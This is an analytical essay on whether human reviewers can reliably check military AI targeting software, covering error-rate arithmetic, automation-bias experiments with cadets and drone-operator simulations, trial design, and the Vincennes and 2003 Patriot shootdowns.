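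Even a fair count would not show how much of the reduction in staff came from AI. Maven also gave the corps direct access to satellite images and a digital system for passing requests between analysts, commanders and firing units. Probasco describes the older process as manual and full of inefficiencies. Replacing phone calls and retyped coordinates with a shared digital system could eliminate hundreds of jobs without any image recognition. The corps could have measured the AI's contribution by running the same exercise with the recognition software switched off.

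The claim is still plausible as a statement about labour, because clerical work takes up much of a large staff's time and computers are good at it. But fewer people also means less human attention for each target. According to Probasco, army leaders hope that Maven will let units make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. At that rate, twenty people would have 72 seconds of combined working time for each decision. A staff of 2,000 would have two hours, although they would spend much of it on tasks that Maven now performs.

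### When the more accurate system causes more wrongful attacks

All these comparisons would be easier to use if they reported wrongful attacks and misses separately. A single accuracy score gives both errors equal weight, which can make the more dangerous system look better.

Suppose that analysts and a program each examine the same 1,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers.

| | Analysts | Program |
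|---|---|---|
| Launchers recognised | 60 | 95 |
| Launchers missed | 40 | 5 |
| Other vehicles marked as launchers | 9 | 27 |
| Total errors | 49 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 95.1% | 96.8% |

The program is more accurate because it misses far fewer launchers. But if a force attacked every marked vehicle, the program would cause 27 wrongful attacks and the analysts would cause nine. If a miss counts as 1 and a wrongful attack as 20, the total harm is 545 for the program and 220 for the analysts. The program does less harm overall only if a wrongful attack is less than about twice as bad as a miss.

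The ranking also depends on what share of the vehicles on the road are launchers. If only one in 100 is a launcher, the program will make about 30 errors per 1,000 vehicles and the analysts about 14, even though neither has become better or worse at recognising launchers. A laboratory test on images in which half the vehicles are launchers will make the program look better than it would be on a real road.

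These results alone are not a reason to reject the program, because engineers could raise its threshold so that it marked only the vehicles it scored highest. If it then wrongly marked nine vehicles, as the analysts did, it would be better than them if it still recognised 75 launchers and worse if it recognised only 50. A tester therefore has to compare the two at the same false alarm rate, or across a range of thresholds, instead of at whatever setting the manufacturer chose. Analysts have thresholds too, and ordering them to be more careful will usually make them miss more launchers.

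### What a fair trial would need

Each published comparison leaves out something a better trial could include. Suppose an air force wants to know whether a program or a team of analysts is better at identifying launchers in drone video.

The organisers would first collect scenes from places that are new to both the people and the machines, and confirm on the ground what each vehicle was. The scenes should include decoys, damaged launchers, camouflage and ordinary vehicles that resemble launchers. Deception should be tested because it may hurt the performance of one group much more than the other. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. He thinks it works best in large offensives against unhidden targets. He gave no matching figure for people,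 so a separate team should try to fool both groups, with equal time to prepare for each.

The program and the human analysts should get the same data. If a company may spend a week cleaning the files for its program, the analysts should also get a week to organise them, and whoever runs the trial should publish how long each side took. The analysts should be people who normally do this work, and they should use their usual tools. Otherwise, the trial would partly measure how well they cope with unfamiliar tools.

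People and machines should also get the same amount of time, counted from when the video arrives. The organisers could ask for one answer after 30 seconds and another after 30 minutes. The machine may do better at 30 seconds, when people have barely seen the scene, but worse at 30 minutes, when they have compared the scene with older images. DASH 3 compared a machine after one minute with people after 19, so it could not show what the same people would have achieved by spending the other 18 minutes improving the machine's draft.

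To avoid rewarding luck, the organisers can use half of the scenes to find the best program and the best crew, then score those two on the other half. They should also publish the results for all the other programs and crews. Each side should give a single answer for every vehicle, or decline to answer. Otherwise, a program that offers ten guesses will be right more often than an analyst who offers one, even though the force can't attack on all ten.

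Scoring is simple when the organisers know what each vehicle was. For plans, they need human judges, who should see every plan in the same format and not know who or what produced it. At least two judges should score each plan separately, against criteria that the organisers published beforehand. If the judges often disagree about what counts as "tactically valid", small differences between the machine's scores and the people's scores mean little.

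The results should list the share of harmless vehicles wrongly marked as launchers, the share of launchers missed, and how often people and machines each abstained. Reporting the worst mistakes individually would also help, since mistaking an empty lorry for a launcher does much less harm than mistaking a full bus for one. Every answer, human or machine, should come with a confidence level, so that the organisers can check how well confidence matches accuracy.

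The trial must be large enough to measure rare errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between finding 60% and 84% of launchers, by the usual statistical standard, the organisers need to test the people and the machine on about 50 launchers each. Detecting a difference between wrongly marking 1% and 2% of harmless vehicles takes about 2,300 harmless vehicles each. A trial could therefore show which finds more targets but be far too small to show which is more likely to mark a car carrying civilians.

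That number is manageable when decisions are quick. At two minutes per vehicle, 20 analysts could divide 2,300 vehicles among them and finish in under four hours. At half an hour per vehicle, each analyst would need about 58 hours, which would still cost little compared with a live missile test. The organisers would then have to spread the work over days, or deliberately include a long shift if they want to measure how analysts perform when tired.

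The trial also needs a third group, made up of analysts who use the program. A force that buys decision support software will have people use it, and their joint error rate can't be calculated from the two separate ones. If the program detects the decoys that people overlook and people catch the buses that it mislabels, the pair may do better than either alone. If the analysts accept whatever the program marks, the joint error rate will be almost the same as the program's.

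## How well do people check a machine's advice under time pressure?

An analyst who reviews a program's proposals can make two kinds of error. Automation bias means following a machine's advice when it is wrong, or failing to act because the machine gave no alert. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. How often a reviewer agrees with the machine is therefore a poor measure of how well they check it, because a reviewer can avoid rejecting good advice by approving every proposal, or avoid accepting bad advice by rejecting every proposal, without checking any of them.

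An analyst can cause a wrongful attack by accepting a false "launcher" label or by rejecting a correct "airliner" label. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example of algorithm aversion. Errors are harder to notice when an analyst fails to act because the program flagged nothing. If a program draws boxes around vehicles but not around a trailer full of people, an analyst who looks only at the boxes is relying on the program even though it gave no advice about the trailer.

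Amoroso and colleagues suggest several reasons why staff defer to software. The proposal is on the screen, while the reasons to doubt it take effort to find. People also tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Overriding the software can also be riskier for an officer's career, because an officer who wrongly overrides it takes the blame, while one who accepts bad advice can blame the software. These explanations come from general research on judgement, not from measurements of targeting staff.

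### Why reliable machines can be harder to check

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. One likely reason is lack of practice at catching errors. An analyst who reviews 100 proposals a day will see five errors a day if 5% of the proposals are wrong, but only one every ten days if 0.1% are.

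Another reason is that it is partly rational to trust a more accurate machine more. Suppose an analyst notices something odd in an image, and such oddities are five times as common in wrong proposals as in right ones. If the program is right 80% of the time, the chance that this proposal is wrong rises from 20% to 56%, and the analyst will probably reject it. If the program is right 95% of the time, the chance rises only from 5% to 21%, so the proposal is still probably right.

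If a wrongful attack is 20 times as bad as a miss, approval requires about 95% certainty, and the analyst now has 79%. That doubt should be enough to stop the attack, even though the machine is probably right.

If people check a more accurate program less well, the number of mistakes that get through can fall or rise. Suppose a program makes 50 errors in 1,000 proposals and analysts catch 80% of them, so ten get through. If its replacement makes only ten errors and analysts catch 40%, six get through. If the replacement makes 20 errors and analysts still catch 40%, 12 get through, two more than with the original program.

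### The aircraft experiments

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail. They first did five untimed practice rounds in which they learned whether they were right.

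In the ten test rounds that followed, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. They sometimes described its source as extensively tested and trained, and sometimes as still in testing.

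Horowitz and Kahn estimated that, after adjusting for other differences between participants, people with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice in 20% of rounds, compared with 25% for people with some background and 16% for those with the most. They conclude that a little knowledge makes people most prone to automation bias. However, these rates include changes from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong.

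Many participants also had good reason to want help, because on average they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing. Participants who got all five right later changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. The cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the civilians did, in 44.4% of trials compared with 45.1%.

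### What do these percentages count?

The figures of 3.9% and 9.0% look low partly because they seem to be percentages of all trials with AI advice in the five easier rounds, including the roughly half in which the advice was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. In these easier rounds, participants could see enough to work out the right answer. If 702 civilians each played five such rounds and received AI advice in 45% of them, that makes about 1,580 trials, very close to the 1,592 that the researchers report.

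Kahn and colleagues also estimated how often people followed the advice in trials where it was wrong, adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. Cadets followed it in 8.3% of these trials (plausible range 4.4% to 12.1%) and civilians in 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Even these trials include some where the participant had already made the same mistake as the AI and had no right answer to abandon. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and civilians 52%. If they did equally well in the easier test rounds, wrong advice contradicted a right answer in about 200 cadet trials and 410 civilian trials. Cadets gave up their right answer in 20 of these trials (roughly 10%) and civilians in 143 (roughly 35%). The practice rounds had no time limit, so the true shares could be quite different, but the cadets' advantage may be larger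 than it appears from the published rates.

The same problem affects the measure of algorithm aversion more seriously. Kahn and colleagues count participants as averse whenever they received correct advice and did not change their answer. They acknowledge that this can't distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. It also seems to include people whose first answer was already right. About 258 cadet trials and 796 civilian trials would have had correct advice, and Kahn and colleagues count 229 and 718 of these as aversion. A rate of about 90% in each group is hard to believe as a measure of distrust.

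If practice scores are again a fair guide, correct advice contradicted a wrong answer in about 60 cadet trials and 380 civilian trials. The cadets accepted the correction in 29 of these trials, about half, and the civilians in 78, about a fifth. On this estimate, the cadets were better at both resisting wrong advice and accepting right advice. The equal aversion rates would then result from how aversion was defined.

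### Was it the training?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's military and AI training may explain the cadets' results, but say they can't prove it. They did not assign anyone to training at random, and people who choose and get into a military academy differ from other students in many ways. Only 45% of the cadets they contacted completed the survey, for a small amount of course credit, and those who did may have been more conscientious than the rest.

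The civilians also took the test three years earlier than the cadets, in 2022. The researchers argue that this matters little because identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. Their argument works well for skill at the task but less well for attitudes to advice, because chatbots became popular between the two surveys and anyone who used one had a chance to see software present wrong answers as fact.

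When the researchers included AI background in their analysis, it did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice, but attending West Point did. This is evidence against the simplest version of the training explanation. The cadets may have followed wrong advice less often for some reason other than knowing more about AI, such as taking a military identification task more seriously.

### Decisions to kill on random advice

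The cadets resisted most wrong advice, but participants in two other experiments did not. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had people play the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its answer, and participants could change theirs before deciding whether to fire a missile.

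The robot disagreed with participants at random in half the trials. It had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. The researchers had also shown them pictures of children and of the damage done by a drone strike.

| | Students with a robot in the laboratory | Adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
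| Accuracy before the advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final accuracy when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Putting the robot in the room rather than on a screen made no detectable difference, and making it less humanlike had only a small effect. Students' doubt about their first answer mattered more. Those who gave in to the robot had rated their confidence in that answer at 49% on average, compared with 66% for those who kept it. Participants were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, so bad advice may lead people to miss an enemy more easily than to attack a civilian.

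Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and the robot did not deserve the trust it got. But participants had little chance to find that out, because nobody told them whether their answers were right. Someone who is 65% likely to be right and wrongly believes the robot is right 80% of the time should give the robot a 68% chance of being right when they disagree. The number of disagreements was also little evidence that the robot was unreliable, since it disagreed six times in 12 and a robot that was right 90% of the time would have disagreed with a typical student about four times.

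The gap between these results and those from the aircraft experiments is smaller than it looks. Horowitz and Kahn report that people changed their answers in 23% of rounds with advice, but in about half of those rounds the advice agreed with them. If almost everyone who changed did so after a disagreement, the comparable figure is about 46% of the rounds in which the advice disagreed. Participants in the drone task also no longer had the evidence in front of them, whereas those in the easier aircraft rounds could match the picture against a guide.

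*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, seems to point the other way. It reports that participants often doubted whether a computer could understand right and wrong, and none mentioned following it blindly. But they were judging a moral question, where many people think machines have no authority, while Holbrook's participants were trying to remember a symbol. The field study's finding also rests on the reasons participants wrote down, and people who defer to a machine may not describe it that way. A force therefore can't assume that staff who say they distrust the software will catch its errors.

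### Does time pressure itself make checking worse?

The experiments so far give only indirect evidence about the effect of time. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder aircraft rounds. But they treated shorter time limits and more heavily hidden aircraft as a single level of difficulty, so they could not tell which caused the change. Relying more on advice may also be sensible when an important feature is hidden. And the time limit may not have restricted how long people thought about the advice, because Horowitz and Kahn describe it as time to make an identification.

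In the drone experiments, participants could take as long as they liked over the final picture, yet most still gave in when the machine disagreed at random. So people can check badly even without a deadline. These participants lacked evidence because the symbol was no longer visible, and extra time helps a reviewer only if there is still evidence to examine.

Fatigue is a related problem because heavy workloads often come with long shifts. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition* examined people searching for undersea threats with and without software that marks possible targets. People used the software sensibly, but it did not improve their detection or classification when they were alert. When they were tired, their detection with the software did not get worse, but they became more confident in their false alarms. This could weaken any procedure that sends only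 doubtful cases to a second reviewer, because a tired analyst may not report doubt.

To isolate the effect of time, researchers would need to give two groups the same images and advice, keep the evidence on the screen, and allow one group 20 seconds and the other ten minutes. Armed forces could do this cheaply with their own analysts and old imagery. The results would show how many errors get through a shorter review, which the published experiments do not show.

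### What a thorough review costs

In a hypothetical example, a program makes 1,000 proposals, 50 of which are wrong. If a ten-minute review catches 90% of the errors and a 20-second review catches 40%, the longer review misses 5 errors and the shorter one misses 30.

| Review | Errors left | Analyst time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | None |
| 20 seconds for each proposal | 30 | 5.6 hours |
| Ten minutes for each proposal | 5 | 167 hours |

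If the proposals arrive in one day, the thorough review needs about 21 analysts working eight-hour shifts, while the quick one needs a single analyst. A commander under pressure to strike quickly will be tempted to choose the quick review. It prevents 20 wrongful attacks but leaves six times as many errors as the thorough one. The thorough review takes about 161 more analyst hours and prevents 25 more wrongful attacks, or one for every six and a half hours. Few other ways of protecting civilians are likely to take so little work for each attack prevented.

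Reviewers also reject some good proposals, and hurried reviewers may do so more often. If 20-second reviews wrongly reject 10% of the 950 sound proposals, the force misses 95 real targets. A wrongful attack again counts as 20 and a miss as 1, so the total harm is 30 × 20 + 95 = 695. If the thorough reviews wrongly reject 2%, the total is 5 × 20 + 19 = 119.

Staff could also divide their time unequally. Suppose the 200 proposals to which the software assigns the lowest confidence contain 35 of the 50 errors. Spending ten minutes on each of these and 20 seconds on each of the rest would take 38 hours and leave about 12 errors. This would save a lot of time for a modest loss of safety, but it depends on the software assigning low confidence to proposals that are wrong. Reviewers would have only 20 seconds to catch each error it made with high confidence.

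Rosen and Anderson-Samways want operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the targeting cycle. Reviewing each of 1,000 proposals three times, for ten minutes each time, would take 500 hours, so a force that adopted the rule without adding staff would probably shorten the reviews. At 20 seconds per review, the work would take about 17 hours. If 50 of the proposals are wrong and each reviewer misses 60% of those, about 11 would pass all three reviews if the reviewers' errors were independent, and 30 would pass if all three missed the same ones.

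### Training and judging first

Training is the remedy with the most encouraging evidence, though the cadet study can't show that it works. A proper test would randomly assign analysts to different courses and measure how much wrong advice they accept and how much right advice they reject. A course that only warned analysts about automation bias might make them reject more advice, whether right or wrong, which would look like success if the testers counted only the wrong advice accepted.

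Under many proposals, analysts would record their own judgement before seeing the machine's. This prevents anchoring on the advice and leaves a record of what the person thought. But participants in both the aircraft and the drone experiments judged first, and many still abandoned correct answers. Because every participant judged first, the experiments can't show whether people would have done worse without this step, but they do show that it isn't enough on its own, at least when people are unsure of what they saw.

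Holbrook and colleagues point to a similar method called cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they rely on advice. For example, software might show its advice only after a delay or only when someone asks for it. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such methods reduced overtrust, but the participants were planning healthy meals and faced no danger. A forced delay that suits a planner could be fatal to a ship's crew under attack.

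Analysts who judge an image before seeing the program's answer give an independent opinion only if they have not already absorbed the program's mistakes. In one of the three experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. They also applied the same bias to ambiguous cases. An analyst who has spent months watching a program label farm trailers as launchers may begin to make the same mistake. Regular practice on images with confirmed answers would help prevent this, provided the answers did not come from the program.

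### Showing the machine's uncertainty

In the cadet study, participants changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as well tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The matched civilians hardly reacted to the description. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets respond to evidence of reliability, which is useful if the evidence is true. In the experiment, though, the advice was right equally often under both descriptions. A force that labels a weak program "extensively tested" could therefore mislead its best-trained staff the most.

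Designers usually set mine-recognition software to mark objects freely so that it misses few mines, but frequent false alarms can make operators trust and use it less. Telling operators the software's error rate is more precise than describing its reliability in general terms. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) asked people to find mines in sonar images, both alone and with recognition software set to a lower or higher false alarm rate. They told only one of the two groups about the change in the rate.

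If 20% of the objects are mines and the software marks 90% of the mines, a marked object has a 69% chance of being a mine when the false alarm rate is 10%, but only a 43% chance when it is 30%. An operator who doesn't know the false alarm rate can only learn it from experience with many confirmed cases.

Combat identification aids for soldiers raise the same issue, with more dangerous consequences. A device on a rifle sends a signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers it. If there is no answer, the person could be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder has failed. If half the people in an area are friendly and 90% of their transponders work, someone who doesn't answer has a 9% chance of being a friend. If only 70% work, the chance is 23%. A soldier who treats silence as proof of an enemy will mistake a friend for an enemy more than twice as often in the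 second case. A unit that knew the failure rate could require more evidence before firing, but a soldier under fire can't be expected to do the arithmetic, so commanders would have to turn the rate into a simple rule beforehand.

Explanations are less certain to help. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the best designs make users examine an output critically and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. A link to the original drone video is therefore likely to be more useful to a hurried analyst than a paragraph explaining the program's label.

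### Planted errors and limits on pace

Supervisors could test how well analysts check proposals by inserting some that the supervisors know are wrong, as airport security services do when they show screeners false images of weapons. If analysts catch 20 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between about 26% and 54%. Adding 50 planted errors to the 1,000 proposals in the earlier example would raise the share of wrong proposals from 5% to nearly 10%, so analysts would see errors more often and might watch for them more closely.

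The planted errors would have to resemble the program's real ones, because analysts who learn to spot obvious fakes may score well and still approve a bus that the program has labelled "launcher". The system would also need a reliable way to remove every planted proposal before it could reach a weapon, which is a good reason to use planted errors in exercises first.

*Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, a War on the Rocks commentary, similarly proposes that armed forces monitor operators as well as the AI, and compares this to the video monitoring that checks whether drivers are paying attention. Unlike a camera, planted errors can show whether an analyst who is looking at the screen notices what is on it.

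Limiting the pace of reviews would address the problem most directly. A headquarters could cap each analyst at six reviews an hour, or refuse to accept more proposals than its staff can check. Making analysts wait ten minutes before they approve a target would be much less effective, because they could spend the time on something else. Wood and Rebera treat judgement as a finite resource, which supports a cap on workload as well as a minimum time for each decision. Mobile targets may escape while proposals queue, so a sensible cap would apply mainly to deliberate targeting.

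None of the experiments above tested planted errors or a limit on pace with targeting staff. The arguments for both measures are based on arithmetic and on practice in other fields.

### Is human review only nominal?

Amoroso and colleagues argue that human control can shrink to rubber-stamping when superiors reward speed, and they rely on reports of 20-second checks in Gaza. Wood and Rebera add that a person may formally supervise a system without the understanding, time or state of mind needed to intervene. But the cadets had about ten seconds to identify an aircraft and still resisted most of the wrong advice they received. Soldiers using Maven in exercises also switched off algorithms whose accuracy had visibly dropped. These cases suggest that short reviews by trained people are sometimes useful.

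But Kahn and colleagues analysed only rounds in which the cadets could see the aircraft's wings and tail. They excluded the harder rounds because participants could not verify the advice. An analyst who sees only a name, a location and a score is in much the same position as participants in the excluded rounds, and training can't supply the missing evidence. The cadet study therefore doesn't refute the critics' argument, which is strongest in such cases.

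The cadets also received wrong advice half the time, far more often than anyone would tolerate from a targeting program. If Lyell and Coiera are right that people check accurate machines less carefully, the same cadets might follow a larger share of the wrong proposals from a system that was right 95% of the time.

Kahn and colleagues also point out that training individual operators can't fix errors caused by procedures that tell staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. Those errors come from senior officers' decisions, not from anyone's automation bias. A commander can check for excessive trust by comparing the analysts' rejection rate with the program's error rate. If tests show that 5% of proposals are wrong and analysts reject one in 1,000, the analysts are catching at most 2% of the errors.

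## What went wrong when air defences had seconds to decide?

A commander can compare analysts' rejections with a program's errors only if there are many decisions to count. Air defence crews seldom fire, so most public knowledge of their mistakes comes from investigations of a few disasters. The best of these show, almost second by second, how a crew came to shoot at the wrong aircraft.

### How an air defence classifies a track

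A track is the path that a radar builds up from successive echoes of one object. It gives the object's position, height, speed and course, which software compares with stored rules. On the American cruiser USS Vincennes, one rule labelled distant unidentified objects "assumed enemy" if they were flying above 55,000 feet at 1,150 to 2,200 knots (nautical miles per hour). That description fits some missiles but no ordinary airliner.

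The defender can also send a coded radio question, known as IFF (identification friend or foe), which equipment on the aircraft answers automatically. Replies come in several kinds, called modes. Mode 4 is encrypted, so an enemy can't easily fake it. Military and civilian aircraft both use Mode 3, so it does little to tell them apart. A missing reply is ambiguous too, because the target could be a missile or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

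Patriot, an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, combines both kinds of evidence. According to MIT Technology Review, its computers can distinguish between types of missile, and they show the results to the crew as icons. The crew therefore sees a classification, such as "missile", rather than the measurements behind it.

Systems differ in how much they leave to a person. In manual operation, a person classifies the track and orders the shot. In supervised operation, the software classifies the track and proposes or prepares a shot, which a person can approve or stop. In automatic operation, the software fires at any track that meets its criteria unless someone intervenes.

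One ship can use more than one of these modes at once. On the Vincennes, the captain had to turn a key before the crew could launch the ship's long-range missiles. Its one working Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun for last-ditch defence, was in automatic mode but with "hold fire" switched on, and it played no part in what followed.

### Iran Air 655, minute by minute

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off on a scheduled flight to Dubai. It left from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force shared with airlines. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes. Times below are in UTC and distances in nautical miles (1.85 kilometres each).

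| Time | Recorded distance and height | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles, 900 feet | An operator labels the track "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | The identification supervisor checks the airline timetable; the flight is 27 minutes late |
| 06:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | The ship sends its first radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The supervisor reports a military IFF code and a possible F-14 fighter; one of the ship's two main guns jams and the ship turns hard at 30 knots |
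| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; an officer calls out "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft), and the captain raises his hand in acknowledgement |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire, partly because the ship has detected no fighter radar |
| 06:53 | 16 to 14 miles, 11,230 to 12,000 feet | The captain hears that the aircraft is descending, and decides to fire |
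| 06:54:05 | About 12 miles, 12,400 feet | The captain turns the key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The first of two missiles leaves the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits; some 290 people die |

The F-14 report probably began with badly designed equipment. When the supervisor selected the airliner on his screen, its symbol moved with the aircraft, but the area from which his IFF set picked up replies stayed over the airfield until he moved it by hand. He left it there for almost 90 seconds. A military aircraft on the ground could have replied with code 1100 in Mode 2, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, and unusual atmospheric conditions could have carried the signal to the ship. The ship's main computers, which matched each reply to a track, recorded only the airliner's real code, 6760 in Mode 3.

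The false reports of a descent are harder to explain, since the tapes show the aircraft climbing continuously. They came mainly from a petty officer who called out updates at every gap in the conversation, and by the end was shouting. He may have read out distances that others took for heights. A distance falling from 11 miles to 9 could easily sound like a height falling from 11,000 feet to 9,000. Medical experts who studied the testimony suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit that belief.

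The captain's main adviser on air threats passed on the reports without checking the height shown on the console in front of him. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he reacted to people he knew to be reliable.

### Which errors decided the outcome?

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports that the aircraft was descending mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last such report "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that this one report was decisive. He also argued that the F-14 label made little difference, because without it the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile" and the captain would have had to treat it the same way.

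If Crowe was right, the initial label contributed much to the mistake. Local orders required crews to apply that label to every track that began in Iran, even though more than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the Gulf. The Iranian air force's last confirmed attack on a ship had been five months earlier. Crist ordered the rule corrected.

Investigators listed 16 reasons for the captain's decision, and many of them fit an airliner about as well as a fighter. Both would take off from Bandar Abbas, and either could fly inside an air corridor, which an attacker might use as cover. The lack of radar signals was also consistent with both, because an F-14 can attack with its radar off and the ship was unlikely to detect the Airbus's narrow weather radar beam while the aircraft climbed. The two observations that pointed more clearly to a fighter, the military code and the descent, were both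 wrong.

The unanswered radio warnings probably seemed like stronger evidence that the aircraft was hostile than they were. The ship sent nine, five of them on a military frequency, and addressed some of those five to an "Iranian fighter" or "Iranian F-14". The investigators thought that the airline pilot, busy with his climb, was probably not monitoring the civilian distress frequency either. If nobody was listening, nine unanswered warnings were no stronger evidence than one.

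The captain heard about the aircraft roughly four minutes before he fired, and was directing a gun battle for most of that time. Crist put the real decision window at less than a minute. Waiting longer would have let a real attacker get into easier range and made the ship's missiles less likely to stop it. But checking the aircraft's height took only a glance at a console, and several people had the right one in front of them. A short, compulsory check by someone not involved in the gun battle could have fitted into the time available.

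Manual control didn't work smoothly either. One operator pressed a button more than 20 times to request a guidance radar for the missiles. The requests failed because the officer who had to authorise them hadn't completed the steps. He kept pressing "engage" when the console required a weapon selection. He was inexperienced and had qualified only through on-the-job training. If the ship had faced a real missile, the delay could have killed the crew.

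### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

Aegis, the combat system that ran the ship's radar and weapons, correctly recorded a climbing aircraft and a Mode 3 code, but it did not classify aircraft by type. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised it as able to do so, and the ship's radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. A person entered each of the aircraft's on-screen labels, first "unknown assumed enemy" and then "F-14". The official record doesn't support the common claim that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew overruled it.

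The system also displayed its correct measurements awkwardly. The four large screens in front of the captain and his advisers could not show height as it changed, so anyone who wanted it had to look down at a small text display. Crowe recommended adding "ascending" or "descending" to the large screens.

The claim is partly true. The investigators concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. On USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, two men judged from the aircraft's altitude and Mode 3 code that it was a civilian flight carrying pilgrims. They said they told an officer, but he did not recall hearing it. The captain of the Sides also judged the aircraft harmless, but partly because it wasn't heading for his ship.

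Kahn and colleagues' description of the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion therefore needs qualifying. The crew disregarded accurate measurements, but they had no correct "airliner" label to reject.

### What the Navy tried next

Crist also suggested a programme to measure how stress affects people who run complex warships. The Office of Naval Research later sponsored one called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Its researchers put Navy teams through simulated air attacks in a mock-up of a cruiser's control room, varying the workload and how ambiguous the tracks were.

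In *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report that the existing displays served experienced officers poorly in these tests. The scenarios were intense peacekeeping missions close to shore, much like the Vincennes' situation. The team built a prototype that combined scattered data into displays designed around the way officers think. Some displays helped officers compare a track with familiar patterns, while others supported explanation-based reasoning, in which officers build a story to account for the evidence.

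This approach makes sense for an error like the one on the Vincennes, where the crew had a coherent story about an F-14 and a measurement that contradicted it. A display that showed the measurement next to the story would make the contradiction harder to miss. But a poor result with old displays doesn't prove that new ones prevent wrongful attacks. A simulation also can't reproduce a crew's belief that they may be about to die.

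The programme also ran an experiment in which training strategies significantly changed how well teams performed, but the results on the effect of stress level were inconclusive. Confusing displays and poor teamwork may therefore do more harm than fear, and may also be easier to fix.

### The Patriot incidents of 2003

During the 2003 Iraq war, a Patriot air defence system gave its operators a wrong classification, whereas in the Vincennes case people had misread correct data. Early on 23 March, local time, a Patriot missile killed both crew members of a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's inquiry.

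The battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its computer displayed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, flying straight at the battery. The crew had about one minute to decide. They queried the Tornado's IFF, got no answer and fired in self-defence, following their rules of engagement.

The computer's criteria were very broad because engineers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide rather than on those Iraq was known to have. A Tornado descending to land happened to meet them. If the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. In sequential testing terms, another look would have been very valuable, but the crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on generic threats rather than on recognising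 false alarms.

The lack of an IFF reply misled both the computer and the crew, because the computer used it as one criterion for recognising a missile and the crew used it to check the computer. A single fault on the aircraft could therefore cause both the misclassification and the failure to catch it. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had failed without the aircrew knowing, most likely because of a power failure that did not trigger a cockpit warning.

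The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, a simpler unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counts this as a contributory factor, but the codes would have helped only if the Tornado could still reply in that mode. There is no firm evidence that its IFF responded to any interrogation during the mission.

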